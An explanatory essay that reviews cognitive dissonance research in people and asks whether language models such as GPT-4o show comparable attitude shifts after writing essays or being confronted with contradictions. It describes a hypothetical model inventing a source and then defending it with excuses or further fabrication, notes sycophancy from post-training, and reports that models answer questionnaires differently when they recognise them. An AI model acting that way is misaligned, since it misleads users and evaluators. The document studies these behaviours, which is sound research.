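# Do language models show dissonance-like behaviour when confronted with their own inconsistencies?

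## What dissonance theory says and what it would predict for a language model

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, or when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. People who feel this discomfort tend to justify themselves, change their minds or change what they do. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also contradict themselves, and users often point this out. The models' replies can read a lot like those of a person in the same position. It is much less clear whether anything in the model corresponds to the process Festinger described, or whether a more ordinary explanation accounts for the replies.

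In a hypothetical exchange, a user asks a model whether it ever makes up sources, and the model answers that it never does, because honesty matters to it. A few minutes later, the user asks for research on sleep and memory, and the model cites a nonexistent article, complete with an author, journal and year. The user searches for the article, finds nothing, and quotes both statements back to the model.

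The model might reply that the article is probably behind a paywall, or offer another false reference to support it. Either reply is defensiveness, which means protecting an earlier statement by denial, new justification, blame-shifting or further fabrication after someone has shown it to be wrong. If the model withdraws the article instead, that is a warranted correction. Suppose the user also disputes a real reference without giving a reason. If the model withdraws that one too, it has capitulated, which means giving up a correct answer under pressure without a good reason to change. Whether or not the model changes its claims, its tone may shift, for example towards repeated apologies or stiff, heavily hedged sentences.

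None of this is evidence of dissonance by itself, because a librarian with no stake in the matter would also withdraw the false article. Behaviour counts as dissonance-like only if the model's attitude, tone or justifications change systematically, and by more than they would if the same contradiction appeared in someone else's text.

### Festinger's theory

Festinger used "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own behaviour. Many pairs of cognitions are unrelated, but two related ones are dissonant if, considering those two alone, the opposite of one would follow from the other. His example is a person who knows that only friends are nearby but still feels afraid. So dissonance is a psychological relation rather than a strictly logical one, and two cognitions can be dissonant for one person but not for another with a different history.

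*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) treats the size of dissonance as a function of D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the dissonances that involve a given cognition and C is the sum of the consonances, meaning the cognitions that fit it. If someone knowingly told a lie and had one reason for telling it, equal in weight to the knowledge that it was a lie, the ratio is 1/2. With four such reasons, it falls to 1/5. Important cognitions weigh more than trivial ones, so breaking a cherished principle should trouble people more than breaking a minor rule.

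In the theory, the discomfort acts as a drive, like hunger. A person can relieve it by changing the behaviour, as when a smoker who learns of the health risk quits. If that is too hard, they can change a belief or add new ones that fit the behaviour, as when the smoker seeks out articles critical of the medical research. Later experimenters added trivialisation (deciding that the conflict does not matter) and denial of responsibility. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) lists both as alternative ways of regulating dissonance.

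All of these ways of reducing dissonance have easy counterparts in a chatbot's replies. The paywall excuse adds a belief, "it was only meant as an illustration" trivialises the inconsistency, and "your question was ambiguous" shifts responsibility to the user. With so many options, nearly any reply fits the theory after the fact, so an experimenter has to decide in advance which one to measure.

### Induced compliance

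In an induced-compliance experiment, subjects argue for a view they do not hold, and the experimenter then measures their attitude. Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the classic one at Stanford with 71 male students. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told students in two of the three groups that a paid helper had failed to turn up, and asked them to tell the next subject that the tasks had been fun. He offered one group a dollar for this and the other twenty dollars. The "next subject" was a student the experimenters had hired. The third group served as a control and received no such request.

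Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know which group anyone belonged to, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. The control group averaged −0.45, the twenty-dollar group −0.05 and the one-dollar group +1.35. The difference between the two paid groups was significant at the .03 level. Festinger and Carlsmith explained this with the ratio above. Twenty dollars is ample reason for a small lie, so C is large and little dissonance remains. One dollar is barely a reason, so more dissonance remains, and those students could most easily reduce it by deciding that the tasks had not been so dull.

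The result rests on 20 students per group, after the experimenters excluded 11 others, seven of them from the one-dollar group. Some had seen through the set-up, two had told the woman that the tasks were really boring, and one had asked for her phone number so that he could explain things later. Vaidis and colleagues point out that, in this kind of exclusion, the people who resist the task tend to hold the strongest attitudes. Leaving them out makes attitude change easier to find.

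Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. Subjects write an essay for a position they oppose. The experimenter reminds the "high-choice" group that they may refuse and instructs the "low-choice" group to write. Someone who felt free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for the essay, and so should feel more dissonance and move further towards the position they defended. An essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o uses the same contrast.

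### Induced hypocrisy

The example of the invented user differs from paying someone to lie, because the model professed a good principle, broke it, and was then shown that it had. The closest human match is the induced-hypocrisy experiment. *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy* (Fointiat, 2008) describes its two parts: subjects publicly endorse a principle they already accept (commitment), and the experimenter gets them to recall times when they failed to live up to it (mindfulness). Dissonance should arise only when the two are combined, and the easiest way to reduce it is to behave better.

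In *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms* (1991), Aronson, Fried and Stone reminded college students of times they had not used condoms, then had them argue for condom use. These students showed less denial and stronger intentions to use condoms than those in the control conditions. Because intentions are easy to state, Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, including Elliot Aronson, looked for behaviour that an experimenter could observe. For *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (1992), they went to a campus swimming pool in California during a drought.

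A woman posing as a member of the campus water office stopped 80 female swimmers on their way to the showers. Some answered questions that brought out their wasteful habits, such as whether they always turned the water off while soaping. Some signed a flyer that urged others to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" The hypocrisy group did both, and a control group did neither. A colleague in the shower room, who did not know what each swimmer had done, timed the showers with a waterproof stopwatch.

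The control group showered for 302 seconds on average and the hypocrisy group for 221, a difference significant at the .05 level. Swimmers who only answered the questions or only signed the flyer averaged roughly four minutes, and neither group differed significantly from the hypocrisy group. In the overall test of the two-by-two design, neither the questions, the flyer nor the two together had a significant effect. In each of the three treated groups, 14 of 20 swimmers turned the water off while soaping, against 7 of 20 controls. The textbook claim is that people need both the questions and the flyer. These results are equally consistent with any reminder about water saving some water, which Dickerson and colleagues accept they cannot rule out, although they think it unlikely.

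Fointiat's experiment on safe driving raises a similar doubt. Six of the 24 students who had only written in favour of the driving rules volunteered to hand out leaflets, as did 8 of the 24 who had also listed their own offences. The rate rose to 14 of 22 only when a group had worked out the arguments together before each member listed offences alone. The wider literature supports the effect more strongly than its explanation. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 38 studies, nine of them unpublished, and found that the procedure changes both intentions and behaviour. But a reminder of past lapses may be enough without any public commitment, and too few studies had measured discomfort to establish whether the procedure causes it.

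The swimmer study differs from the chatbot case in ways that matter for adapting its design. The swimmers' lapses came before they signed anything, whereas the model broke its word after giving it. The swimmers also reported their own lapses in a friendly survey, whereas the chatbot's user makes an accusation and may want an apology. The human experiments found that behaviour improved, so the nearest equivalent in a model would be fewer fabrications later in the conversation than after a plain reminder to be accurate. Defensiveness may also be a response to dissonance, but the evidence for that does not come from the hypocrisy studies.

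### Rival accounts

Psychologists have never agreed on why these effects occur. Aronson's self-consistency account narrowed Festinger's theory by proposing that dissonance arises when people do something that violates their view of themselves as good, competent and rational. A conflict between two beliefs that have nothing to do with the self should therefore not cause dissonance. The hypocrisy procedure comes from this account, since few people think of themselves as hypocrites. For a language model, the account would predict a stronger reaction to violating its professed honesty than to giving two different figures for a town's population. But the two cases are not fully distinct, because a wrong figure may also count against the model's competence.

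According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by watching what they do and under what conditions. An onlooker who sees a man praise a dull task for one dollar concludes that he must have liked it a little. If the man is paid twenty dollars, the onlooker attributes the praise to the money. Festinger expected the same pattern, but Bem's theory explains it without inner discomfort.

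Dissonance theory says that inconsistency causes tension, while Bem's account does without it. In a 1974 experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper, participants took a placebo pill and were told that it would make them tense, relax them or do nothing. The encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* reports no attitude change among those who had been given a high degree of choice about writing their essay and expected the pill to make them tense. They could attribute any unease about the essay to the pill. On Bem's account they felt no such unease, so the pill should have made no difference. Bem's theory also has trouble explaining induced hypocrisy, since an onlooker who hears about someone's long showers should conclude that they care less about saving water.

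Claude Steele proposed that people want to protect a general sense of their own worth, and that being consistent is only one way to do so. If so, they should be able to tolerate a contradiction once they have affirmed another value that matters to them. Steele and Thomas Liu reported in 1983 that giving people a chance to affirm such a value reduced how much their attitudes changed after they wrote an essay against their own views. An analogous test would have a model write about an unrelated value before it is confronted with its inconsistency. If the model then defended itself less, or shifted its attitude less, neither Bem's account nor Festinger's original one would readily explain the result.

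*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) implements three of these accounts in software. It uses Google's language model Gemma 2 to play characters in simulated versions of old experiments, including the boring task. Before the "Festinger" character acts, a chain of prompts lists its behaviour, attitudes and beliefs and checks them for conflict. If the conflict matters enough, the program records that the character feels discomfort, generates three possible resolutions and stores the most plausible one in memory. The "Aronson" character follows the same steps but counts only conflicts with its view of itself as moral or competent. The "Bem" character answers three questions about itself instead.

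All three characters reproduced the human pattern after much tuning by hand. A fourth, without such a chain of prompts, showed no attitude change in any condition. So a model can act out any of the three theories when its instructions contain the theory, but in this set-up it did not do so unprompted. Because the characters were invented people with invented memories, we can infer little from them about how an assistant reacts to contradicting itself. The results also illustrate how hard it is to tell the theories apart by their outcomes, which Matyas and colleagues note is a problem in the human experiments too.

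### The 2024 replication

Comparing models with people requires knowing how people behave, and the evidence on that has changed. Vaidis and colleagues ran the largest dissonance experiment so far, in which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people. They modelled it on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had found a very large effect with ten people per group. Reviewers approved the design and analysis plan before anyone collected data.

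In two of the three groups, students wrote arguments for higher tuition fees, which most of them opposed. (Two laboratories used a different unpopular policy.) The first group was reminded that they could refuse, while the second was simply told to write. The third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other matters that a university committee might look into. The main test included 3,822 people after exclusions. As intended, the reminder made students feel freer to decline. On a nine-point scale of how free they felt, the first group averaged 6.50 and the second 4.44.

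The degree of choice had no detectable effect on the students' attitudes. Support for the fee rise averaged 2.60 out of 9 after an essay under high choice and 2.66 under low choice. The difference, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was −0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Earlier meta-analyses had put the effect of induced compliance at 0.51 or 0.81. Writing the essay did raise support, as the group with the neutral topic averaged 2.14, which gives a d of 0.26 against the high-choice writers. Most laboratories had also asked for the students' opinions at least a week beforehand, and the changes from that baseline showed the same pattern. Support rose by 1.00 point under high choice, 0.97 under low choice and 0.47 after the neutral essay.

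Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, commented in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the essay effect "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory". It may, but people who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for a policy may simply persuade themselves, without any discomfort. Against this, Vaidis and colleagues point out that both groups of essay writers reported feeling more conflicted than the neutral group (d = 0.58 for the high-choice writers). But their further analysis weakens this point, because the high-choice writers who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up less favourable to the fee rise, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort drives the change. People with firm views may have both disliked the task and kept their opinions.

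Several psychologists objected to the conclusion, and the original team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that the low-choice group felt too free. Its average rating of perceived choice was near the middle of the scale, so those students may also have had dissonance to reduce. The team replied that researchers in nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived choice in their low-choice groups and had still interpreted their results as support for the theory. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. The team answered that this was a correlation, and that students with strong prior views might both feel less free and change their attitudes less.

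The Harmon-Joneses also suspected that pandemic face masks might have given students something else to blame for their unease, and that a filler task at the start might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had blamed the masks, the essay effect should have disappeared too. They added that if a short filler task can eliminate dissonance, dissonance would hardly ever occur in daily life, because people are nearly always in the middle of something.

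The objection about perceived choice seems the most serious, and Sleegers and colleagues concede that it warrants some scepticism about their result. Their best reply is that the older evidence is weak. Across 104 experiments of this type, the others averaged about 17 people per condition, and none had registered its analysis in advance. An experiment needs 86 people per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of them had that many. The same list includes Steele and Liu's self-affirmation work, with one experiment of about 13 people per condition and another of six. Sleegers and colleagues claim to have shown that one standard way of producing the effect is unreliable, not to have refuted dissonance theory.

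### How a model comes to write its reply

A language model predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, including novels, arguments on internet forums, and psychology textbooks with chapters on Festinger. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once. In a chat, the window normally holds the conversation so far, with markers showing which turns came from the user and which from the model. The model's earlier promise never to invent sources and the user's complaint are both in the window as text.

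Context carry-over means that any of that text can influence the next reply, whoever wrote it. A model that has just written three arguments for higher fees still has them in its context window when someone asks what it thinks of higher fees, and it may rate the fees more favourably for that reason alone. The human counterpart is self-persuasion, which the 2024 replication could not rule out.

To turn a model that predicts text into an assistant, developers post-train it on example conversations and on judgements of its replies. The model acquires most of its manner during this stage, including the habits of apologising, accepting corrections and professing honesty. Post-training can also produce sycophancy, the tendency to fit an answer to what the user seems to want instead of to the evidence, because the people who judge replies often prefer agreement. The model may therefore have learned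 to say "I never make up sources" without having the stable self-concept that Aronson's account requires.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A change in a model's attitude or tone after a confrontation could have several explanations. The model may tend to restore consistency among its own statements, which would be dissonance-like whether or not it feels anything. The change may be carry-over from earlier text in the context. It may also be learned deference, in which the model gives way because users who complain usually want it to. Or the model may be imitating human dialogue, since people in its training text act uncomfortable and make excuses when caught out, and the likeliest continuation of such a scene is similar behaviour.

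Authorship is the most useful thing to vary in a test for dissonance. Irving Janis and Bert King tried a version of this in the 1950s and found that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who heard one or read one aloud. Festinger and Carlsmith mention this result and Janis and King's explanation that improvisers think up new arguments. That explanation is hard to rule out in people, because improvising a speech takes different mental work from listening to one. With a model, an experimenter can keep every word the same and change only the marker that shows who wrote it. If the model reacts just as strongly when the text is attributed to someone else, dissonance isn't needed to explain the reaction. Tests for choice-supportive bias, which is greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it, need the same control.

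A change in a model's tone is weaker evidence of dissonance than a change in its attitude. A deferential model may apologise more for its own false reference than for a stranger's simply because apologising for a stranger's mistake would be out of place. A change in its confidence, or in how it rates the disputed claim, is harder to explain as politeness.

The 2024 replication made free choice a weaker test of dissonance. A model whose attitudes are unaffected by choice is behaving as the students in that replication did. A model that shows a large choice effect may resemble textbook accounts of dissonance more than it resembles people, which would suggest imitation.

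Imitation is generally the hardest of the four to separate from dissonance-like consistency, because a good enough imitation would respond to everything that people respond to. Testing for self-affirmation effects may help a little, because they are less familiar from ordinary conversation than guilt or excuse-making, though they do appear in the psychology literature that models learn from. The predictions in the table below are derived from the accounts above, and a defender of any account could dispute an entry.

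| Explanation | Does authorship matter? | Does free choice matter? | Does the importance of the principle matter? | Does self-affirmation matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance-like consistency | Yes: a stronger reaction to the model's own text than to the same words from someone else | Yes on the classic view, but a null result now counts for little | Yes: stronger for honesty than for a trivial rule | Yes on Steele's and Aronson's accounts: a weaker reaction afterwards |
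| Context carry-over | No, if the wording is identical | No | No, once length and wording are equal | Only if its content bears on the disputed topic |
| Learned deference to users | Hardly for claims; perhaps for apologies | No | No: the user's insistence matters instead | Only if it hints at what the user wants |
| Imitation of human dialogue | Yes, since people defend their own words | Probably, and perhaps more than it does for real students | Yes | Uncertain: only if the pattern is familiar from training text |

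## Classic dissonance experiments repeated on language models

Induced compliance is the easiest of the classic procedures to try on a chatbot, since chatbots routinely write essays on request. In the best-known attempt, *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), psychologists had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. Its ratings moved towards the position it had argued, and they moved further when the prompt had offered it a choice of essay. The psychologists concluded that the model had developed a functional analogue of the human sense of self, but added that this did not make it conscious. The team included Mahzarin Banaji of Harvard and Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the critics of the 2024 human replication.

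### The Putin essays

Study 1 consisted of 150 separate conversations on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, 50 in each of three conditions. The researchers began each conversation by asking for about 600 words of material for a future experiment. In the pro-Putin condition, they told the model that it could freely choose whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had some anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones. In the anti-Putin condition, they offered the same choice but said they had pro-Putin essays and needed more anti-Putin ones. In the control condition, the model wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

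In the next message, Lehr and colleagues told the model that it would now do an unrelated task. They asked it not to base its answers on the essay and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin from its broad knowledge of the world. They included this instruction to guard against sycophancy, since someone who asks for an essay praising Putin may well admire him. The model then answered four questions on seven-point scales: how good a leader Putin is, how good he is for Russia, how effective his economic policies have been, and how visionary he is. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

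GPT-4o's ratings drifted from day to day and varied between accounts, so the researchers ran the conversations in sets, each containing one from every condition, on the same account and day. They discarded and reran the few conversations in which the model refused. Sometimes the model's verbal rating didn't match its number. For example, it might call Putin slightly to somewhat bad, which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5. The preregistered analysis plan had no rule for this, so the researchers averaged the two ratings and also reported each separately.

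The researchers combined the four ratings into a single score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score was 1.04 after a pro-Putin essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after an anti-Putin essay. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a news article about the research, reports the differences in raw points. After choosing to write a positive essay, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher than after choosing to write a negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher.

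Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that context carry-over from the essay could explain all of this, even with the instruction to ignore it.

### What the choice added

Study 2 tested whether carry-over was enough to explain the results of Study 1. It had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the prompts from Study 1. In the other half, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay, ending the prompt with a sentence such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They reasoned that carry-over depends on what the essay contains, so it should make no difference whether the model had nominally chosen to write it.

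It did make a difference. The table gives the average scores that Lehr and colleagues report and each essay's effect size compared with the control essay.

| Essay | Average when ordered | Effect (d) when ordered | Average with choice | Effect (d) with choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | 0.85 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Anti-Putin | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |

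Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. In the choice condition, the pro-Putin and control averages differed by 1.236 and the spread was about 0.45, so d was about 2.75. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

A direct comparison of the two pro-Putin conditions gives a d of 0.98 in favour of choice. For the anti-Putin essays d is only 0.25, and the difference was not significant with the numerical ratings alone (P = .069). But the control scores were slightly higher under choice, which inflates the pro-Putin difference and reduces the anti-Putin one. Measured from the matching control, the pro-Putin shift grew from 0.95 without choice to 1.24 with it, and the anti-Putin shift from 0.81 to 1.09. Choice therefore added just under 0.3 in each direction, and Lehr and colleagues found both additions significant.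 About three quarters of the shift occurred without choice, so even on their own reading most of the effect could be carry-over.

They also describe the effects as enormous by human standards, but d is a poor basis for that comparison because it divides the effect by the spread of answers. In a human experiment, that spread reflects differences between people. Here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same thing again, which can be very little. In a pilot on Putin's impact on Russia, the gap between positive and negative essays was 2.4 points when the model had no choice about which to write and 2.9 points when it did. The values of d were 5.9 and 18.8, largely because the answers within each group were nearly identical when the model had a choice. In a pilot on Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, some groups had no variation at all, so d could not be calculated.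 The raw shifts are easier to interpret, and one and a half or two points out of seven is still a large shift for a short essay to produce.

### Other explanations for the choice effect

GPT-4o might simply have written better essays when it had a choice, and better essays might have influenced its later ratings more. To check, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays on clarity, how positively they portrayed Putin, how highly the author seemed to think of him, and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them. They had planned to ask about persuasiveness directly, but Claude consistently refused to rate pro-Putin essays as persuasive.

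The essays differed slightly between conditions. Pro-Putin essays averaged 6.41 out of 7 for positivity with choice and 6.28 without. Controlling for all four essay ratings reduced the estimated choice effect only from 0.56 to 0.53. Both estimates are for the gap between pro- and anti-Putin essays, so they combine the two directions. The small reduction makes a large difference in quality less likely, but the ratings were a crude measure. Clarity averaged between 6.87 and 6.97 in every condition, which left almost no variation to control for. A more convincing test would be to paste essays written under choice into conversations that begin with an order, and see how the model then rates Putin.

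The wording of the prompts is a stronger objection. The free-choice prompt mentioned both sides, explained what the researchers needed and asked for the case for Putin being "either a good or a bad leader". The other prompt mentioned both kinds of essay at the start but then insisted on one of them. Any of these differences might affect what GPT-4o wrote later, and each condition in the main study had only one wording. Lehr and colleagues suspected that ordering a positive essay might lead GPT-4o to infer that the user liked Putin.

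The researchers also ran and reported 12 pilot studies. In the first two, choice strengthened the effect of negative essays but not of positive ones. The third was hard to interpret, partly because ChatGPT's memory feature had behaved differently in the two control groups. A fourth, on China's president, Xi Jinping, found no significant choice effect with 20 conversations per condition. They then added a question after the essay, such as whether the model agreed that it had "just freely chose[n]" to write it. With that addition, four of five small pilots showed a significant choice effect on at least one test.

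The Harvard article says the work on Xi and El-Sisi replicated the result. In the preprint's supplement, the Xi result appears only after the researchers added the extra question. The El-Sisi pilot had 15 conversations per essay condition and showed the choice effect only for positive essays. The later study of 900 conversations is much better evidence than any of these. But the pilots suggest that the choice effect depends on the wording, the question and perhaps the model version, whereas the effect of the essay itself appeared nearly every time.

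It is also unclear whether GPT-4o had an attitude for the essays to contradict. In the first pilot, it rated Putin's leadership at about 3.98 after a control essay, where 4 means neither good nor bad. Festinger's students, by contrast, had a definite opinion of the peg and spool tasks. A model that starts near the midpoint and shifts toward whichever side it wrote for may not be resolving any conflict. Bem's self-perception theory, which was meant for people whose attitudes are weak or unclear, would fit this better than Festinger's dissonance theory.

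### The dispute over authorship

Lehr and colleagues published the results in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and changed "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance". Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) responded in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* with a letter to the journal and three new experiments.

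They repeated Study 1, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. They did this once on the chat website and once through the API, which programs use to query a model. In a third version, they put the whole exchange into a single message and labelled each part as written by the user or the model. In every condition, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's position, whoever had written it.

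This removes most of the support that Study 1 gave to dissonance, because the ratings shift even when the model has no essay of its own to be consistent with. Authorship could still make a difference. To find out, we would need to compare how far the ratings move after the model's own essay with how far they move after the same words from a user, but the letter's argument is based on the shift appearing in every condition. If a supplied essay moved the ratings by one point and the model's own essay moved them by one and a half, carry-over would explain the first point, and the extra half point could still be dissonance-like.

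Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiments do not test the main result of Study 2. They argue instead that everything a model writes depends on its context window, so a "context window effect" is compatible with other explanations, and the question is why a particular piece of text has the effect it does. Models often respond to trivial changes in wording or formatting, which nobody would explain by saying that the model has a self, and they argue that Lehr and colleagues had not shown that their choice effect was any different.

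The argument shifts the burden of proof, which seems fair because each condition used only one wording. If the effect held across 20 different wordings of the offer of choice and 20 of the order, it would be much harder to attribute to a quirk of phrasing. But Cummins and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a model cannot meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Chat systems mark who wrote each turn, and post-training teaches models to treat the turns differently. Experiments would have to measure whether those markers affect attitudes.

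In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say they never claimed GPT-4o was sentient, only that it mimics human dissonance. They are right, since the original paper says the results do not show consciousness or free will. But Cummins and colleagues mainly objected to the "analog" of selfhood, and denying sentience does not answer that objection.

The reply also presents new data that, according to Lehr and colleagues, "invalidate" the letter's evidence. To answer the authorship objection, such data must show a larger shift after the model's own essay than after an identical one from the user. The case for selfhood would also require that being given a choice matters more when the model is the author, because a reader told that someone else freely chose to praise Putin might take the praise more seriously too.

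### A human effect that may not exist

Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o must have something that functions as a self, because its attitudes changed more after a nominal choice. They reason from human psychology, where people change their attitudes more after an act they feel they chose, and the major theories explain this by reference to the self.

The first step is now in doubt, because students in the 2024 replication moved towards their essay's position by about the same amount whether or not they had a choice about writing it. Lehr and colleagues call GPT-4o's large shift when ordered to write the essay "atypical in studies of humans", but this result is the closest of theirs to the replication, while GPT-4o's extra shift when given a choice resembles the findings of older studies.

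Eddie Harmon-Jones would presumably reply that the replication's low-choice students felt too free for a proper test. If he is right, people may show the effect, and the model may really resemble them. The two experiments also differed in how forcefully they took choice away, since "I insist" is much stronger than a plain instruction. So the comparison doesn't refute the claim that the model behaves like people, but a choice effect in a model can no longer count as matching an established fact about people.

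The model may have learned the textbook account in training. In the Harvard article, Steven Lehr says that dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" in the way biases about social groups are. But the same article describes the experiments as standard in introductory psychology courses, and training data that covers a large share of the written record will include many accounts of them. The choice prompt also followed the usual wording of human experiments. A model could learn from such accounts that people who freely write an essay come to agree with it, and then continue the conversation accordingly.

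The model could also have learned the choice effect from ordinary writing. People tend to speak more warmly of what they chose to do than of what someone made them do, and their language may follow this pattern even if choice has little effect on their attitudes in a laboratory. In either case, the model would show a choice effect without any tendency to resolve conflicts among its own statements.

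### How to test for knowledge of the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark for examining this problem in other famous experiments. It did not test dissonance, but much of its design would apply to dissonance experiments.

Its clearest example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. A participant does an easy task, saying which of three lines matches another, after several people working for the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. Bose uses about 37 per cent as the human conformity rate. In the version for models, five scripted participants write a wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model responds. The prompt describes this as a routine group task in the "blind" condition and as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in the "named" condition. Bose also ran both conditions with invented strings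 of symbols instead of lines, so that there would be less text for the model to remember.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the blind condition, but when the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed in 83.3 per cent of the critical trials, more than twice the human rate. With the invented symbols, the rate when the prompt named the experiment was 39.2 per cent. In some conforming replies, the model gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

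Llama 3.3 70B did conform when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. It followed the group in 46.2 per cent of trials with the original lines but only 3.8 per cent with the invented symbols. The difference suggests that the model was relying on memory of the original experiment, although some models made more mistakes on the symbol task when working alone, which complicates the comparison. Without the symbol trials, the result might have been reported as a rough match with human conformity.

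The same thing did not necessarily happen with the Putin essays. GPT-4o showed the choice effect even though its prompts never mentioned dissonance, so they correspond to Bose's blind condition, where gpt-oss-120B did not conform at all. The effect could still depend on recognisable features of the set-up, such as offering a free choice while pleading for one kind of essay, but Bose has not yet tested whether such cues are enough. Bose's label may also have worked as an instruction, since "conformity experiment" is a fairly strong hint about what to do. Bose proposes testing this with wrong labels, for example by calling the conformity task an experiment on something else.

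Other tasks gave different results. Naming the experiment made little difference to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but the model's estimates of invented quantities were very close to the number. Bose points out that these estimates may be reasonable, as the number was the only information available.

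In a dissonance test with an invented politician, the model would know nothing about this person beyond its own essay, so the essay would probably have a huge effect for reasons unrelated to dissonance. It would be more useful to test whether free choice increases that effect. An experimenter could also name the experiment, then tell some copies of the model that it found free choice strengthens attitude change and others that it found free choice weakens it. If the ratings followed the description, the model would be reproducing what it had read. If choice had the same effect under both descriptions, that explanation would be less likely.

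Bose found no sunk-cost effect under any condition. People often continue with a failing project because they have already invested in it. Some psychologists think they do this to justify the earlier decision, which would make this the closest of Bose's tasks to dissonance. Past investment almost never affected gpt-oss-120B's choices, even when the prompt named the effect, so having information about an experiment does not guarantee that a model will reproduce its result. However, the finding comes from a single model, and the prompts made it fairly plain that continuing had poor prospects and was the worse option.

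Models can also answer a questionnaire differently when they recognise it. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* compared models' answers when they could and could not recognise a health questionnaire. On an alcohol questionnaire, OpenAI's o1 models scored in the hazardous range when they could not recognise it and lower when they could. The GPT-4o models shifted more on the mental health questionnaires. The direction and size of the shift depended on the questionnaire and the model family, so no single correction would remove the effect. Recognition could also affect ratings on a seven-point scale that follows an essay, and Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o.

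### Theories in the prompt and scores from another model

In the simulation by Matyas and colleagues, the characters changed their attitudes only when the software gave them one of the three theories to follow. In the Putin study, GPT-4o changed its ratings without a theory in its prompt. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the characters had memories of finding the task tedious, and such memories can counteract the influence of what they later told someone else. GPT-4o's conversation contained no comparable text.

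Matyas and colleagues reached their results through a process of "stabilisation", in which they ran the simulation, checked the output and revised the set-up until it behaved steadily. In early versions, every character waited in the same local café before going to the laboratory. The café clashed with some characters' personalities or needs, so the software registered dissonance before the experiment had begun. The team fixed this by giving each character its own starting place.

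Matyas and colleagues consider this tuning useful because it exposes assumptions that the original theories left unstated. But because the tuning aimed to reproduce the human result, a successful match is only limited evidence that models show dissonance. The café example also shows that a program that looks for conflicts will easily find some.

The simulation also complicates the self-affirmation test. All three kinds of character, including the one built on Bem's theory, changed their attitudes less after affirming a personal value. For the Festinger and Bem characters, the effect occurred when the value they happened to affirm fitted the task. A model becoming less defensive after self-affirmation would therefore be weaker evidence for Steele's account, unless the experimenter ensures that the affirmed value is unrelated to the later question.

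In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) used a rubric to look for dissonance. They used GPT-4o to write 20 scenarios containing some conflict, and a smaller version of it to produce 200 variations. They gave these to Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 405B, then scored the replies for contradiction (0 to 4), internal consistency (0 to 2), complexity of rationalisation (0 to 3) and context sensitivity (0 to 2). They report that the models contradicted themselves but tempered this with extensive rationalisation.

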